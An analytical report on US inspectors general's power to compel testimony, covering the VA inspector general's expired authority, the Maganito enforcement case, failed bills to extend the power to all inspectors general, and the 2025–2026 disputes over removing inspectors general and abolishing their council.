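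| Department of Veterans Affairs IG | Anyone except current federal employees and witnesses "as part of any criminal proceeding" | Ten days to respond | Yes, if the subpoena will interfere with an ongoing investigation | 31 May 2025 |

The Department of Defense's IG got the power to compel testimony in a defence law of October 2009. A few months earlier, the office had withdrawn a report on the department's briefings for retired officers who worked as television commentators. It said its evidence was inadequate, partly because the former senior officials who devised and ran the programme had refused interviews.

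The grant, now section 408(i) of title 5, closes that gap almost completely. The IG can subpoena testimony from any witness "necessary" to the office's work, such as a retired general, a missile manufacturer's engineer or a subcontractor's bookkeeper, even in an audit where nobody suspects a crime. The IG must tell the Attorney General seven days beforehand but does not need permission. Since Justice Department lawyers normally have to enforce the subpoena if the witness refuses, an IG would be unwise to ignore their objections.

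The Department of Health and Human Services' (HHS) power comes from a law on civil penalties for conduct such as billing Medicare for treatment that never took place. Section 1320a-7a(j) of title 42 lets the department's Secretary use the Social Security Act's subpoena power, which covers testimony, and delegate it to the IG. The Energy Department tried to set up the same arrangement for itself in 1978, but for HHS, Congress approved it in the statute.

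The delegated power is much narrower than the Defense one. The IG can use it to question a clinic's former billing clerk about false claims, but not to ask a retired official why a vaccine programme ran late. Under the law, the Secretary "may" delegate the power, so the IG has it only as long as the Secretary allows. This is awkward for an office that might want to investigate the Secretary's own decisions.

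The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC) is a group of IGs that Congress created in March 2020 to oversee pandemic spending. It can subpoena testimony from people outside the federal government without notifying the Attorney General, and the Congressional Research Service found no other specific limits on how it does so. Most of its members cannot compel testimony through their own offices, but the committee can, for example, compel a lender's former manager to testify about emergency loans.

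The committee oversees only specific funds, and a witness can object to questions unrelated to them. Congress originally set the committee to close on 30 September 2025. The tax and spending law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, extended it to 30 September 2034 and added that law's own spending to the funds it oversees.

### The steps in the VA's law

The VA's power came from the Strengthening Oversight for Veterans Act of 2021, which President Biden signed on 7 June 2022. The law covered any testimony the IG needed for the office's work, so its scope was close to that of the Defense grant, but its procedure was different.

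Only the IG could issue a testimonial subpoena, and the IG could not delegate the decision to a deputy or a regional manager. The IG first had to notify the Attorney General, who had ten days to block the subpoena by objecting in writing. The only permitted ground for objecting was that the subpoena would interfere with an ongoing investigation.

The law did not require the Attorney General to explain the interference and gave the IG no way to contest a veto, so the ground for a veto was less narrow in practice than it sounds. An Attorney General acting in good faith would probably use the veto to protect a wiretap or an undercover operation. The law did little to stop one who wanted to shield a former colleague, apart from the publicity that came with having to tell Congress the number of objections.

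The IG also had to tell the witness, where practicable, that a subpoena was coming and offer a chance to testify voluntarily. If the witness still refused, the IG had to travel, as far as practicable, to a place near the witness's home or workplace. A nurse who had retired from a VA hospital in Maine and moved to Arizona would not have to fly to Washington. Enforcement worked the same way as for document subpoenas.

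Every six months the office had to report to Congress how many subpoenas it had issued, how many people it had interviewed under them, how often the Attorney General had objected, and any difficulties it had encountered. The Congressional Research Service thought the reporting requirement and the 2025 end date might mean Congress wanted to judge the power by the VA's experience with it.

### Six subpoenas and one refusal

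VA OIG gave the first full account of the results in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley dated 12 April 2023. The IG, Michael Missal, had sent the Justice Department four proposed subpoenas since June 2022, all for former VA employees, and the department had objected to none. One of the four agreed to testify after learning that a subpoena was on its way. Missal served the other three, of whom two testified without difficulty and one, a doctor in Montana, refused.

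The later reports add three more subpoenas. In the six months to September 2023, Missal issued one and his staff finally interviewed the Montana doctor (VA OIG, 2024). The office served none in the following six months but interviewed a witness it had subpoenaed earlier, according to its next report (VA OIG, 2024). VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) records two more for April to September 2024, both to former employees. One of them had testified, and the other was due to testify in October.

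| Period | Subpoenas served | People interviewed under subpoena | Attorney General's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to 12 April 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| April to September 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| April to September 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| April to September 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total to September 2024 is six subpoenas and five completed interviews, with a sixth interview scheduled. The total for the whole time the power existed may be higher, because the table has no figures for October 2024 to March 2025. The power ended two months into the last period shown.

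Six is a small number for an office with more than 1,000 staff. In the six months to September 2025, its lawyers reviewed 354 subpoenas in support of criminal investigations, according to VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for that period. The office served no testimonial subpoenas in those months.

The office may have issued few subpoenas because most former employees were willing to talk anyway, and it may have kept the power for cases where documents had left an important gap. Others may have agreed to an interview because they knew the office could force one. The witness who gave in after learning of a planned subpoena is direct evidence of this, but the law required the office to count subpoenas, not people who changed their minds before one was issued. The power's true effect is probably larger than the count of six subpoenas, but nobody can say by how much.

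Missal described the results modestly, telling Grassley that the first two interviews gave "helpful additional context" for a report by the office's healthcare inspectors. That doesn't suggest that either interview overturned what the inspectors already believed. The half-yearly reports give the number of people who testified but not what the office learned from them, so Congress could see how often the IG used the power but had little basis for judging whether it was worth having.

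The numbers are stronger evidence about whether IGs would abuse the power. Missal did not call large numbers of witnesses, and in the periods he reported, the Justice Department never thought that one of his subpoenas would interfere with a case. But his authority was temporary, and he knew that Congress would read the figures. An IG with permanent power and no duty to report might behave differently.

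The VA's short record has become the main public evidence on what happens when an IG can compel testimony, because the laws that give the Defense, health and pandemic offices this power do not require them to report how often they use it. Defense would otherwise be the natural comparison, since its IG has had the power since 2009 and can use it for almost any kind of inquiry.

### The doctor in Helena

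James Paul Maganito was chief of staff at the Fort Harrison VA Medical Center in Helena, Montana. The IG received complaints that he had given substandard medical and surgical care to two patients, one of whom worked under him, and that the hospital had not responded properly. According to the government, he did not take part in an interview that VA rules required of him as an employee, and he declined a voluntary one after he left.

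Missal subpoenaed Maganito on 21 September 2022. On 13 October Maganito came to the interview with a lawyer but refused to testify because he no longer worked for the VA, although Congress had written the law for former employees. The IG's office tried to settle the matter with his lawyer and failed, and in December a federal prosecutor in Montana asked the district court to enforce the subpoena.

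Magistrate Judge Kathleen DeSoto set a timetable for written arguments on 13 December and ruled on 26 April 2023. Her order, *United States of America v. Maganito* (U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, 2023), rejected every objection he raised.

The government had a good case for needing Maganito's testimony, arguing that only he could explain his own decisions. The IG wanted to know whether the hospital's policies had failed, including its system for deciding which procedures each doctor may perform, or whether he had chosen to act outside them. The VA would need to fix its rules if the policies had failed, and its supervision of senior doctors if he had acted outside them.

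Maganito mainly argued that the IG had no authority over the matter. He said that the law let the IG investigate only the misuse of federal money, and that the complaints against him were ordinary malpractice claims, which concern the private rights of a few patients. DeSoto found no such limit. The IG's job includes investigating abuse and mismanagement in the VA's programmes, and the two complaints were part of a wider inquiry into whether the hospital had allowed poor care to continue.

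He also used the trucking companies' argument from *Truckers United*, saying that the IG had taken over part of a programme because checking doctors' work and qualifications was the VA's job. DeSoto instead followed the reasoning in *Winters Ranch*, the wool ranchers' case, because nobody had suggested that the VA had stopped reviewing its doctors.

This part of her reasoning is a little awkward because she also wrote that the lack of any routine VA investigation into the complaints was at the core of the IG's inquiry. A critic could say the IG was doing a review that the agency had neglected. The better answer is that the IG was asking why the hospital had neglected that review, and had no power to discipline Maganito or decide which procedures he could perform.

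He next objected that the IG had not followed the procedure Montana law sets for obtaining health records. DeSoto held that federal law governed a federal subpoena about a federal hospital. The federal health privacy rules let hospitals and doctors disclose patient information to agencies that oversee health care, including the VA's IG. She thought Montana's extra steps would probably interfere with what Congress wanted, since an IG could hardly run a national inquiry under fifty sets of state rules.

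Maganito then argued that his testimony was not relevant enough, relying on the 1995 case *In re McVane*. In that case, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had subpoenaed personal financial records of a failed bank's former directors and their families, and the Second Circuit required a stronger justification for the families' records. DeSoto pointed out that the IG wanted to ask Maganito about his own decisions as chief of staff. The directors in *McVane* had not objected to handing over records about their work for the bank.

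He also complained that it was unfair for the IG to tell him little about the allegations when he could face criminal charges for false answers. DeSoto replied that he could still invoke the Fifth Amendment to avoid incriminating himself and could say so if he did not remember something. He claimed extra privacy because he was now a private individual, and she answered that Congress had excluded only current federal employees.

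Maganito also suspected bad faith because he had tried to complain about Glenn Schubert, an IG inspector who was one of six staff members who took part in the October meeting. But Maganito did not tell the court what his complaint was about or how it had affected the decision to subpoena him, and DeSoto required more than suspicion.

Finally, Maganito argued that the lack of detailed notice violated his right to due process. DeSoto relied on *Hannah v. Larche*, where the Supreme Court held in 1960 that officials under investigation by the Commission on Civil Rights had no right to know the specific charges or who had made them. The Commission could gather facts but could not punish anyone, and the same was true of the IG. If another body later sued or prosecuted Maganito, he would get the usual protections then.

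The court issued its order 217 days after the subpoena. He appeared and refused after 22 days, the court set its timetable about two months later, and it ruled four and a half months after that. The IG's staff interviewed him in June 2023, roughly nine months after the subpoena. That is quick compared with the disputes over documents that lasted two years or more, but it is a long time if patients are at risk and the inspectors are waiting to make recommendations.

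DeSoto's order is useful to other IGs but does not bind other courts, and the subpoena to Maganito was easy to justify. He had run the hospital's clinical staff, the complaints were about his own conduct, and he had already missed an interview he was required to attend. A junior engineer at a subcontractor could make a stronger case that their testimony was not relevant or that the subpoena was too burdensome. Maganito did not dispute that the IG had followed the steps in the 2022 law, so the order does not settle exactly what those steps require.

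### Witnesses in criminal proceedings

One undecided point is the scope of the ban on calling "any witness as part of any criminal proceeding", a phrase the law does not define. Read narrowly, the ban would stop the IG from subpoenaing testimony for a grand jury or for a prosecution that had already begun. A broader reading would also cover criminal investigations that had not yet led to charges.

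Congress imposed the ban out of an understandable concern that if an IG could compel testimony without a grand jury's rules, agents might use the IG's interview to build a criminal case. This would be a bigger problem than sharing subpoenaed documents with prosecutors, because compelled testimony creates new evidence, often against the person speaking.

Missal was cautious when Grassley asked him about Charmain Bogue, the former VA education executive, partly because her case might involve crimes and the ban might therefore apply. He wrote that prosecutors might be unable to use testimony his office took without legal authority, so he would act in such cases only "in close coordination with the Department of Justice".

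Missal worried that a court might later decide the law had barred him from calling Bogue, and that his interview would then have damaged a prosecution. He did not say that the law did bar him. On the narrow reading, he could probably have called her unless a criminal proceeding was under way, but he could not know in advance which reading a judge would choose.

DeSoto's order gives some indirect support to the narrow reading. Maganito said that his testimony could have criminal consequences, but DeSoto enforced the subpoena because any prosecution would be a separate matter. If the possibility of charges made an interview part of a criminal proceeding, she would have had to refuse to enforce it. But Maganito never raised the ban, and a judge who heard a full argument about it might disagree.

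An IG can reduce the risk by waiting until the Justice Department has decided not to prosecute, but that decision may take years. Even then, a witness who fears that prosecutors could change their minds can claim the Fifth Amendment until the time limit for charges has passed, which is five years for most federal crimes.

The VA's power was therefore most useful in cases like Tomah and Biloxi, where prosecutors had no obvious interest in the former managers, and least useful against former officials suspected of taking money, who have the strongest reasons to refuse to testify. The Defense and PRAC grants of subpoena power do not contain the ban, but their witnesses have the same Fifth Amendment right.

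### After May 2025

The VA inspector general's power to compel testimony expired on 31 May 2025 under the 2022 law, but subpoenas issued before that date remain enforceable.

VA OIG's report for April to September 2025 still describes the office as "authorized" to subpoena witnesses and says that the IG had no difficulties using the authority. It mentions neither the authority's end date nor a renewal. The wording is almost identical to that of earlier reports, so it is poor evidence that the power survived. According to VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), Cheryl Mason, who signed the report, has led the office since August 2025, so she arrived after the end date.

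Unless Congress passes a new law, a VA doctor who resigns today can again refuse an interview, as Maganito did, and no judge can order him to attend.

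## The dispute over giving every inspector general power over testimony

The House passed bills in 2016, 2018 and 2021 to let every inspector general (IG) subpoena testimony, but none has become law. The first two passed by voice vote, with sponsors from both parties. The 2021 bill had almost the same safeguards, but by then Republicans on the House oversight committee had come to distrust some of the officials who would use the power. Most opponents accept that a former official can frustrate an investigation by staying silent, but they doubt that this happens often enough to justify a new power over private citizens, or that the safeguards would stop an IG who wanted to misuse it.

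### Why the bills stopped

A bill to grant the power appeared in the Congress of 2009–10, and a House committee approved another in 2014. The first to get past committee was the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which Representative Jason Chaffetz, the Republican chair of the House oversight committee, introduced in May 2015 with members of both parties. Its main purpose was to settle which agency records an IG could see, but the House version, passed in June 2016, also covered testimony. The law that Congress passed later that year covered access to records but not testimony.

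The public record doesn't show why the provision was dropped. Representative Steve Russell, an Oklahoma Republican, told the House two years later only that it "did not make it into law". The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's report *IG Independence and Empowerment Act* (2021) lists the earlier bills but doesn't give a reason either. The House had already approved the provision, so it was presumably dropped in the Senate or in talks between the two chambers.

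Russell tried again with H.R. 4917, which dealt only with testimony. The Congressional Record's *IG Subpoena Authority Act* (2018) contains the bill and the short debate, in which nobody spoke against it. The House passed the bill on 26 September 2018, but it lapsed when that Congress ended without Senate action.

In 2021 the Democratic majority in the House put nearly the same text into H.R. 2662, a much larger package that would also have limited the President to nine grounds for removing an IG and restricted who could fill a vacancy. The committee approved it by 22 votes to 18, and the House passed it that June. Congress later included amended versions of several of its provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2023. The Congressional Research Service noted that the testimony section was not among them but gave no reason. The objections that committee Republicans raised in 2021 are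 the best available clue to why it was left out.

A Senate bill, S. 1794, took a lighter approach. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2021, and it lapsed with that Congress. The only new power over testimony that Congress granted in that period was a temporary one for the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Congressional Research Service thought Congress might prefer to expand such powers in steps, but Congress let this one expire in 2025.

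The main IG bills of the current Congress have other aims. The penalties in H.R. 5799, the FALCON Act, would not affect a retired official. H.R. 9725, from July 2026, would abolish the council that was supposed to supervise the new subpoenas.

### Three IGs, the Attorney General and Congress

Under H.R. 2662, if the Department of Labor's IG wanted to subpoena testimony from a retired manager about a training contract, the IG would first have sent a request to a panel of three other IGs, chosen by the chair of CIGIE, the IGs' coordinating council. The panel would have had ten days to decide, or twenty if it needed more information, and a majority could have refused. If the panel agreed, the IG would have notified the Attorney General, who would then have had ten days to block the subpoena because it would interfere with an ongoing investigation. If the Attorney General did nothing, the IG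 could have issued it.

The two reviews would therefore have taken at most thirty days, a modest delay compared with the nine months the VA's IG needed to interview one reluctant doctor. After the reviews, the retired manager could still have refused and made the government go to court.

| Control | H.R. 4917 (2018) | H.R. 2662 (2021) | S. 1794 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three IGs | Must approve each subpoena | Must approve each subpoena | None |
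| Attorney General | Has ten days to block it if it will interfere with an investigation | Same as 2018 | Gets seven days' notice; the IG must consider any objection |
| Detailed rules | CIGIE regulations | CIGIE guidelines | CIGIE standards and training |
| Reports to Congress | A description of use in the IG's half-yearly report | Same as 2018 | No special requirement |

Kathy Buller, the Peace Corps IG who led CIGIE's work on legislation, told the House committee in June 2018 that the panel was "unnecessary" but that IGs did not object to it. She asked for two changes to the 2018 bill. It let only the IG sign a subpoena, which could have left an office without the power during a long vacancy, and it required CIGIE to write formal regulations, which is a slow process. The 2021 bill let an acting IG sign during a vacancy and replaced the regulations with guidelines. The first change mattered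 because 13 offices whose IGs the President appoints had no confirmed IG in June 2021.

Neither bill gave the panel's members a test to apply, so they could have approved any request that looked reasonable to them. They would also have been ruling on requests from colleagues who might rule on theirs as members of the next panel. *The Push to Grow the Capacity of Inspectors General* (Gestiehr, 2023), a law review article that supports the power, suggests asking whether the IG has jurisdiction, is acting in good faith and needs information relevant to the inquiry. Its guidance would also make an IG consider whether there is another way to get the evidence. A test like this would make the panel's review more than a formality, especially if the panel had to put its reasons in writing.

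Gestiehr wants Congress to strengthen S. 1794 by copying the VA's law, including the Attorney General's veto and the requirement to count subpoenas. The count would improve on the 2018 and 2021 bills, which required only "a description" of how an IG had used the power. An IG could meet that requirement with a paragraph that told Congress very little.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Supporters argue that some evidence exists only in people's memories. In a letter to the committee, Buller described cases from an informal survey of IG offices. In one, a bank's loan officer was the only person who could identify someone connected with a suspect borrower, and the bank would not make the officer available. In another, an IG wanted to know whether health care contractors had told patients which services they were entitled to. The contractors' records did not show this, and the IG could not make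 their staff explain.

According to Gestiehr, Horowitz testified that the lack of power to subpoena testimony had undermined or delayed nearly every significant review his Justice Department office had completed since he became IG in 2012.

This evidence is limited because the people who wanted the power chose the cases, left out the agencies' names and did not say how many offices answered the survey. Russell told the House that "many cases" had gone cold but gave no number. He also said that IGs had identified more than $45 billion in potential savings in fiscal year 2016, nearly half of it through investigations. If anything, that figure supports the opponents' case, because nearly all those offices did the work without the power to compel testimony.

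The VA inspector general said only that the first interviews under subpoena provided useful context, which suggests that documents and willing witnesses usually provide most of the information.

Supporters can reply that the documents are sometimes false, and that reading them more carefully is then not enough. In another of Buller's cases, the owner of a small business had received two federal grants for overlapping proposals. An employee confessed to destroying company papers and creating new ones at the owner's request, and then the other people involved stopped talking.

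Yet a subpoena might have achieved little here, because the people who knew most about the forged papers could have claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. The loan officer is a better example, since nothing in the letter suggests that the officer did anything wrong. The power would probably be most useful with such witnesses, who have information but little to fear from giving it.

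### Whether silence is really free

In *POGO Supports Grant of Testimonial Subpoena Power to Inspectors General*, Brian, writing as director of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonpartisan watchdog group, told the sponsors of H.R. 4917 that an employee can escape an IG's reach just by resigning. She made the same complaint about subcontractors suspected of fraud.

An official who resigns and refuses to testify can still face consequences, since an IG can publish the refusal and it may harm the person's chances of another public job. Buller's own letter contains evidence that embarrassment can work. Several former officials refused to speak to auditors but agreed after the IG reported them to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. An opponent could fairly ask why other IGs can't do the same.

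Inspectors general can ask a congressional committee to help them get testimony from former officials, but the result depends on whether the committee is interested. A well-known former senior official has reason to worry about a call from a committee chair, but a retired regional manager may never get one. The committee may also be controlled by the official's own party. An inspector general's access to evidence should not depend on whether politicians are interested in the case.

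Nobody has measured how many people leave in order to avoid questions. Horowitz told Congress that in more than 10% of the misconduct cases pending at the FBI's own discipline office in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, the employee retired or resigned before the process ended. Departures are therefore common, but some of those people were probably due to retire anyway, and the figure doesn't measure how many would have refused an IG's interview. It also comes from an FBI office, not an IG, so a law for IGs would not directly help that office.

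### What it costs the witness

Opponents also object that the power would extend to private citizens. Courts apply the same lenient test to subpoenas for testimony as to subpoenas for documents, so an IG would need no probable cause, and Gestiehr concedes that a successful challenge is rare. Testimony imposes a different burden, however, because a person can have a lawyer check documents before handing them over but has to answer questions on the spot and risks prosecution for a false answer.

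The Fifth Amendment protects witnesses less in administrative cases than in criminal trials. Gestiehr points out that in an administrative case, the government may treat a witness's silence as a sign of guilt. A former contracting officer who declines to answer might avoid prosecution but lose a professional licence. Gestiehr suggests that such a witness could ask for immunity, but an IG cannot grant it without the Justice Department.

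In 2021, Representative Fred Keller, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed an amendment to ease the burden of these subpoenas. It would have exempted people who had left government before the bill became law, on the view that they had not known they might face a subpoena. It would also have made the inspector general's office pay the legal fees of anyone it subpoenaed. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform rejected it 21 to 18, with all its Democrats voting against it.

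The case for the exemption was weaker. Officials who left in 2019 had worked under a duty to answer IGs' questions about their jobs, so they could hardly call such questions unfair. The exemption would also have permanently protected people who had already refused an interview, including former Attorney General Jeff Sessions. But it would have mattered slightly less each year, and Democrats might have gained Republican votes by accepting it.

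The point about legal fees deserved more attention. Hiring a lawyer to prepare for and attend a day's interview could cost a retired nurse several thousand dollars, even if the nurse had done nothing wrong. Congress could have IGs cover reasonable fees from their own budgets, up to a limit, for former employees below a certain rank, and leave companies to pay for their own executives. This would also give IGs a reason to use the power carefully.

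### Whether other powers are enough

The duplication argument is that the government already has plenty of ways to compel answers. Prosecutors have grand juries, congressional committees have their own subpoenas, and many contracts require firms to cooperate. Causes' *Should Inspectors General Have More Power to Subpoena Contractors* (2018), a summary of the Russell bill for the public, gave a cruder version as the case against the bill. It argued that IGs don't need power over former employees and contractors because federal employees must already cooperate, but that duty doesn't apply to either group.

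Relying on grand juries and congressional committees to compel testimony would still leave a gap. A grand jury investigates crimes, and its secrecy rules would keep most of the testimony from an inspector general who wanted to explain how a hospital or a loan programme had failed. A committee has time for only a few witnesses and chooses them for its own reasons.

A contractual duty to cooperate with an IG binds a subcontractor only if the main contractor passes it on. In one of Buller's cases, an IG discovered that an unauthorised subcontractor was doing most of the work on a large contract. The main contractor had apparently hidden the arrangement from the agency, so it probably did not pass on the standard duty to cooperate. The IG had to rely on subpoenas for documents and could not fully examine whether the billing was false.

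The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal whistleblowers, can already compel testimony. Buller said the office had written to Senate leaders to support the change because the power had helped its own investigations. IGs who oversaw the 2009 recession spending also had the power, through a temporary board that no longer exists. Congress has thus given the power to watchdogs outside the criminal process before, and the argument about duplication did not stop it.

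### A power that offices would seldom use

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected IGs to use the power infrequently, according to Causes. That expectation can support either side of the dispute. The Congressional Research Service warned that if IGs would rarely use the power, Congress would find it harder to justify the panels, notices and reports that come with it.

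Horowitz used the low number as an argument for the power. Causes quotes him as saying of the 2018 bill that IGs would probably not need to use the power once they had it. A witness who knows that a subpoena will follow has less reason to refuse an invitation to testify. The VA's record supports this a little, because one of the first four witnesses it planned to subpoena agreed to talk after learning of the plan. But a prediction that the power will work without being used is hard to test, because the figures would look the same if nobody needed the power.

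Supervising a small number of subpoenas would also take little work. The VA's IG served six in about 28 months, or between two and three a year. If all 70 offices used the power at that rate, the panels would have fewer than 200 requests a year to read, or a few a week, shared among many IGs. The real number would probably be lower because most offices are much smaller than the VA's, although an office that deals mainly with outside borrowers or contractors might need the power more often.

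The Department of Defense would be the best test, because its IG has had the power permanently since 2009. Buller wrote in a letter in the Congressional Record that the office has used it "judiciously and sparingly", and Horowitz told the Senate much the same in 2021. They may well be right, but the law doesn't require the office to publish its figures, so the evidence is mainly IGs vouching for another IG. Sceptics would have less to argue about if Congress required the Department of Defense to report the same counts as it required from the VA.

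### Interference with prosecutions

A badly timed interview can damage a criminal case. An IG who questions a suspect's bookkeeper may reveal what investigators know, and the suspect may soon hear about it. The interview also produces another sworn account, which a defence lawyer can check for differences from the bookkeeper's trial testimony. Because of these risks, the House bills gave the Attorney General a full veto, which S. 1794 reduced to a chance to object.

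The power has had support inside the department at least once. Representative Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, told the House in 2016 that the department's procurement fraud task force had urged Congress to expand it. Contract fraud prosecutors have good reason to want better evidence from IGs. The task force did not necessarily speak for the whole department, and neither did Horowitz, who ran an independent office inside it.

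The record so far suggests that conflicts with prosecutors are rare. The Attorney General did not object to any of the subpoenas the VA's IG reported, and the Department of Defense's IG has for years had to notify the Attorney General, who has no veto. But the VA's IG used the power only a few times and avoided cases that might involve crimes, so he was unlikely to interfere with a prosecution. Giving the power to seventy offices of varying skill would lead to more mistakes.

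A veto prevents those mistakes, but the two House bills, like the VA's law, did not require the Attorney General to explain an objection and gave the IG no way to appeal it. The Justice Department's own IG would be worst off, because the head of the department under review could block a subpoena to a former colleague. S. 1794 avoided this problem but would have let an IG issue a subpoena despite a sound objection. A sensible compromise would keep the veto but require the Attorney General to give the panel written reasons, and each objection would expire on a set date unless renewed. This would still protect investigations that need it, while exposing weak objections to repeated scrutiny.

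### An inspector general with a political motive

The committee's Republicans said in 2021 that their party had supported this power since 2010, but that "recent IG abuses and overtly partisan investigations" had changed their minds about the safeguards. Their statement, signed by James Comer of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, gave three examples.

One was Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's IG, who in their view had gone around the Director of National Intelligence to give Democrats a whistleblower's complaint about President Trump and Ukraine. Another was Christi Grimm, the acting IG for health, whose report on shortages of medical supplies they called misleading and probably political. The third was Horowitz, who had said he would use the new power to question Sessions about separating migrant children from their parents.

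The first two examples are weak evidence about subpoenas. Both concern what an IG told Congress or the public, and neither IG needed to compel testimony to say it. Democrats also believed Atkinson was fired for doing his job.

Sessions is the harder case. Republicans objected that Horowitz wanted to question a former cabinet member about policy decisions. They had a point, because an administration's opponents might like to see its former leaders answer under oath for choices that voters had the chance to judge. But Horowitz's office had been reviewing how the department planned and carried out the policy, which is hard to do well without talking to the person in charge. Whether a policy was right is a separate question from whether officials prepared for it properly, though a skilled questioner could move from one to the other.

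The lack of this power also affected a review that mattered a great deal to Republicans, the one Horowitz's office conducted of the FBI's investigation into possible links between Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia. Horowitz testified that the review would have benefited from subpoenas to people who knew about Christopher Steele, the former British intelligence officer whose reports the FBI had used. His office had also met refusals in its review of Fast and Furious, a gun-trafficking operation during the Obama administration. When a party opposes the power in order to protect its own former officials, it protects the other party's as well.

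Democrats have had more reason to share the same fear since President Trump removed 17 Senate-confirmed IGs in 2025. A President could choose an IG for loyalty, and that IG could summon officials of the previous administration one after another. The Attorney General's veto is meant to protect investigations, so it would not help these witnesses. A judge could refuse to enforce a subpoena issued in bad faith, but the witness would first have to hire a lawyer and show more than suspicion. Keller's proposal on legal fees, which every committee Democrat opposed, would now protect people who served under President Biden.

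H.R. 2662 tried to make IGs more independent by letting the President remove one only for documented reasons such as neglect of duty or abuse of authority. Supporters could say that this limit belonged with the subpoena power, because an IG who can't be dismissed for an unwelcome report has less reason to please the President. Republicans argued that it would prevent a President from removing an IG who was acting for partisan ends. They overstated this, since abuse of authority was one of the permitted reasons, but a President would have had to document the abuse. Without such a limit, Congress would be giving subpoena power over testimony to officials whom the President can replace at will.

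The panel was the main defence against an IG with a political motive. A partisan IG would have needed two votes from colleagues at other agencies, perhaps including some appointed by agency heads rather than the President. That is a fairly good safeguard against one bad appointment, but it becomes much weaker if a President has replaced many IGs at once, because the new appointees would be eligible for the panel and would help choose CIGIE's leaders.

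### The bill that would remove the panel's members

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026* (2026) was introduced as H.R. 9725 in July 2026. Four days later Comer, who now chairs the House oversight committee, had a replacement text ready. Comer's (2026) *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* would abolish CIGIE one year after becoming law and give many of its jobs, including setting standards for inspections and mediating disputes between IGs, to the director of the White House budget office. It contains no general power over testimony.

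It would, however, affect one of the few bodies that already have that power, the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which can compel testimony from people outside government. CIGIE's chair currently chooses the committee's leader, but under the new text the President would.

The ethics group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) published *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which POGO and five other groups signed. PEER's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026) lists Protect Democracy and Public Citizen among the other signatories. POGO (2026) also published a letter against the bill from former IGs who had served under presidents of both parties. In its own letter, POGO argued that Congress created IGs because oversight "must remain independent of the White House".

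If the bill passed, nobody could appoint the panel that the House approved in 2018 and 2021, because there would be no council and no chair. Congress could give the panel's job to a federal magistrate judge, who would be a better choice than the budget director. The budget director works for the President and would be ill-suited to review a subpoena aimed at the President's former staff or critics. A magistrate judge could review each subpoena before the IG issued it, as judges do with search warrants, and would not depend on the President or other IGs for a job.

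## Who can block an inspector general, and who else can compel answers

A magistrate judge could review an inspector general's (IG's) subpoenas before they go out, but only the Justice Department could ask a court to enforce them. The President could still remove the IG, and the White House budget office could still hold up money. Congressional committees, grand juries and some regulators can also make contractors and former officials testify. They can sometimes get answers that an IG cannot, though each has its own limits.

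### When the Justice Department declines to sue

Federal law reserves most of the government's court cases for Justice Department lawyers, who work under the Attorney General. The Inspector General Act makes no exception for subpoenas. If a company ignores one and the department declines the case, the inspector general cannot file it alone, and nobody outside the department normally reviews the decision. A company that expects the department to decline can therefore ignore the subpoena without penalty.

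The arrangement works well enough when the Justice Department has no stake in the dispute, as with the wool ranchers or the doctor in Helena, but badly when an IG is investigating people the department represents. Suppose the Homeland Security IG subpoenas a contractor for its messages with the Secretary's office, and the Secretary tells the contractor that the messages are privileged. The Justice Department would normally defend the Secretary's claim and also enforce the IG's subpoena. Its lawyers can hardly argue both sides, so the Attorney General would have to pick one, and the IG would have no separate lawyer in court.

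The Justice Department's IG would have to ask the department to go to court to enforce a subpoena against one of its former leaders. In 2015 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that officials could sometimes withhold grand jury, wiretap and credit records from the IG. Congress responded with the 2016 law on access to agency records, but it did not change who enforces a subpoena against a private company or a former official.

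A good reason to keep litigation in one place is that a weak case from one IG can produce a ruling that limits the others, as the railroad audit did. An IG's own lawyers might also be slower than the department's to see that a case is weak.

But nobody publishes how often the department turns IGs down. The court rulings involve only subpoenas the department chose to defend, so they probably make the system look more reliable than it is. Congress could require the department to report each refusal, with reasons, to the committees that receive the IG's reports. A stronger remedy would let an IG go to court using the office's own lawyers if the department had not filed a case within, say, 30 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, can already enforce its subpoenas through lawyers it chooses.

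### Removing the inspector general

Since 2008 the President has had to notify Congress 30 days before removing an IG, and since 2022 the notice has had to include a "substantive rationale" with detailed reasons. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed 17 IGs by two-sentence emails that gave "changing priorities" as the reason. In *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Pasternak counts at least four more removals since then. Counts differ partly because this one includes an acting IG.

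Eight of the 17 removed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the President had violated the Inspector General Act by giving Congress neither notice nor reasons. She still refused to reinstate them because they had not shown irreparable harm. Reinstatement might not have lasted, since the President could have removed them again a month after sending Congress the notice and reasons. In October he removed Parisa Salehi, the IG of the Export-Import Bank, and according to Pasternak he again failed to follow the procedure.

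Some of the later removals came soon after the IG had criticised an agency. Paul Martin, the IG for the foreign aid agency USAID, lost his job one day after his office warned that staff cuts and a funding pause had weakened the agency's checks on humanitarian aid. René Rocque, the acting IG at the Department of Education, told House committees on 23 May 2025 that the department was denying her office documents and interviews, and the President removed her on 4 June. The timing doesn't prove the motive, and Public Citizen is a campaigning group, but an IG deciding whether to subpoena a former cabinet secretary will have noticed these removals.

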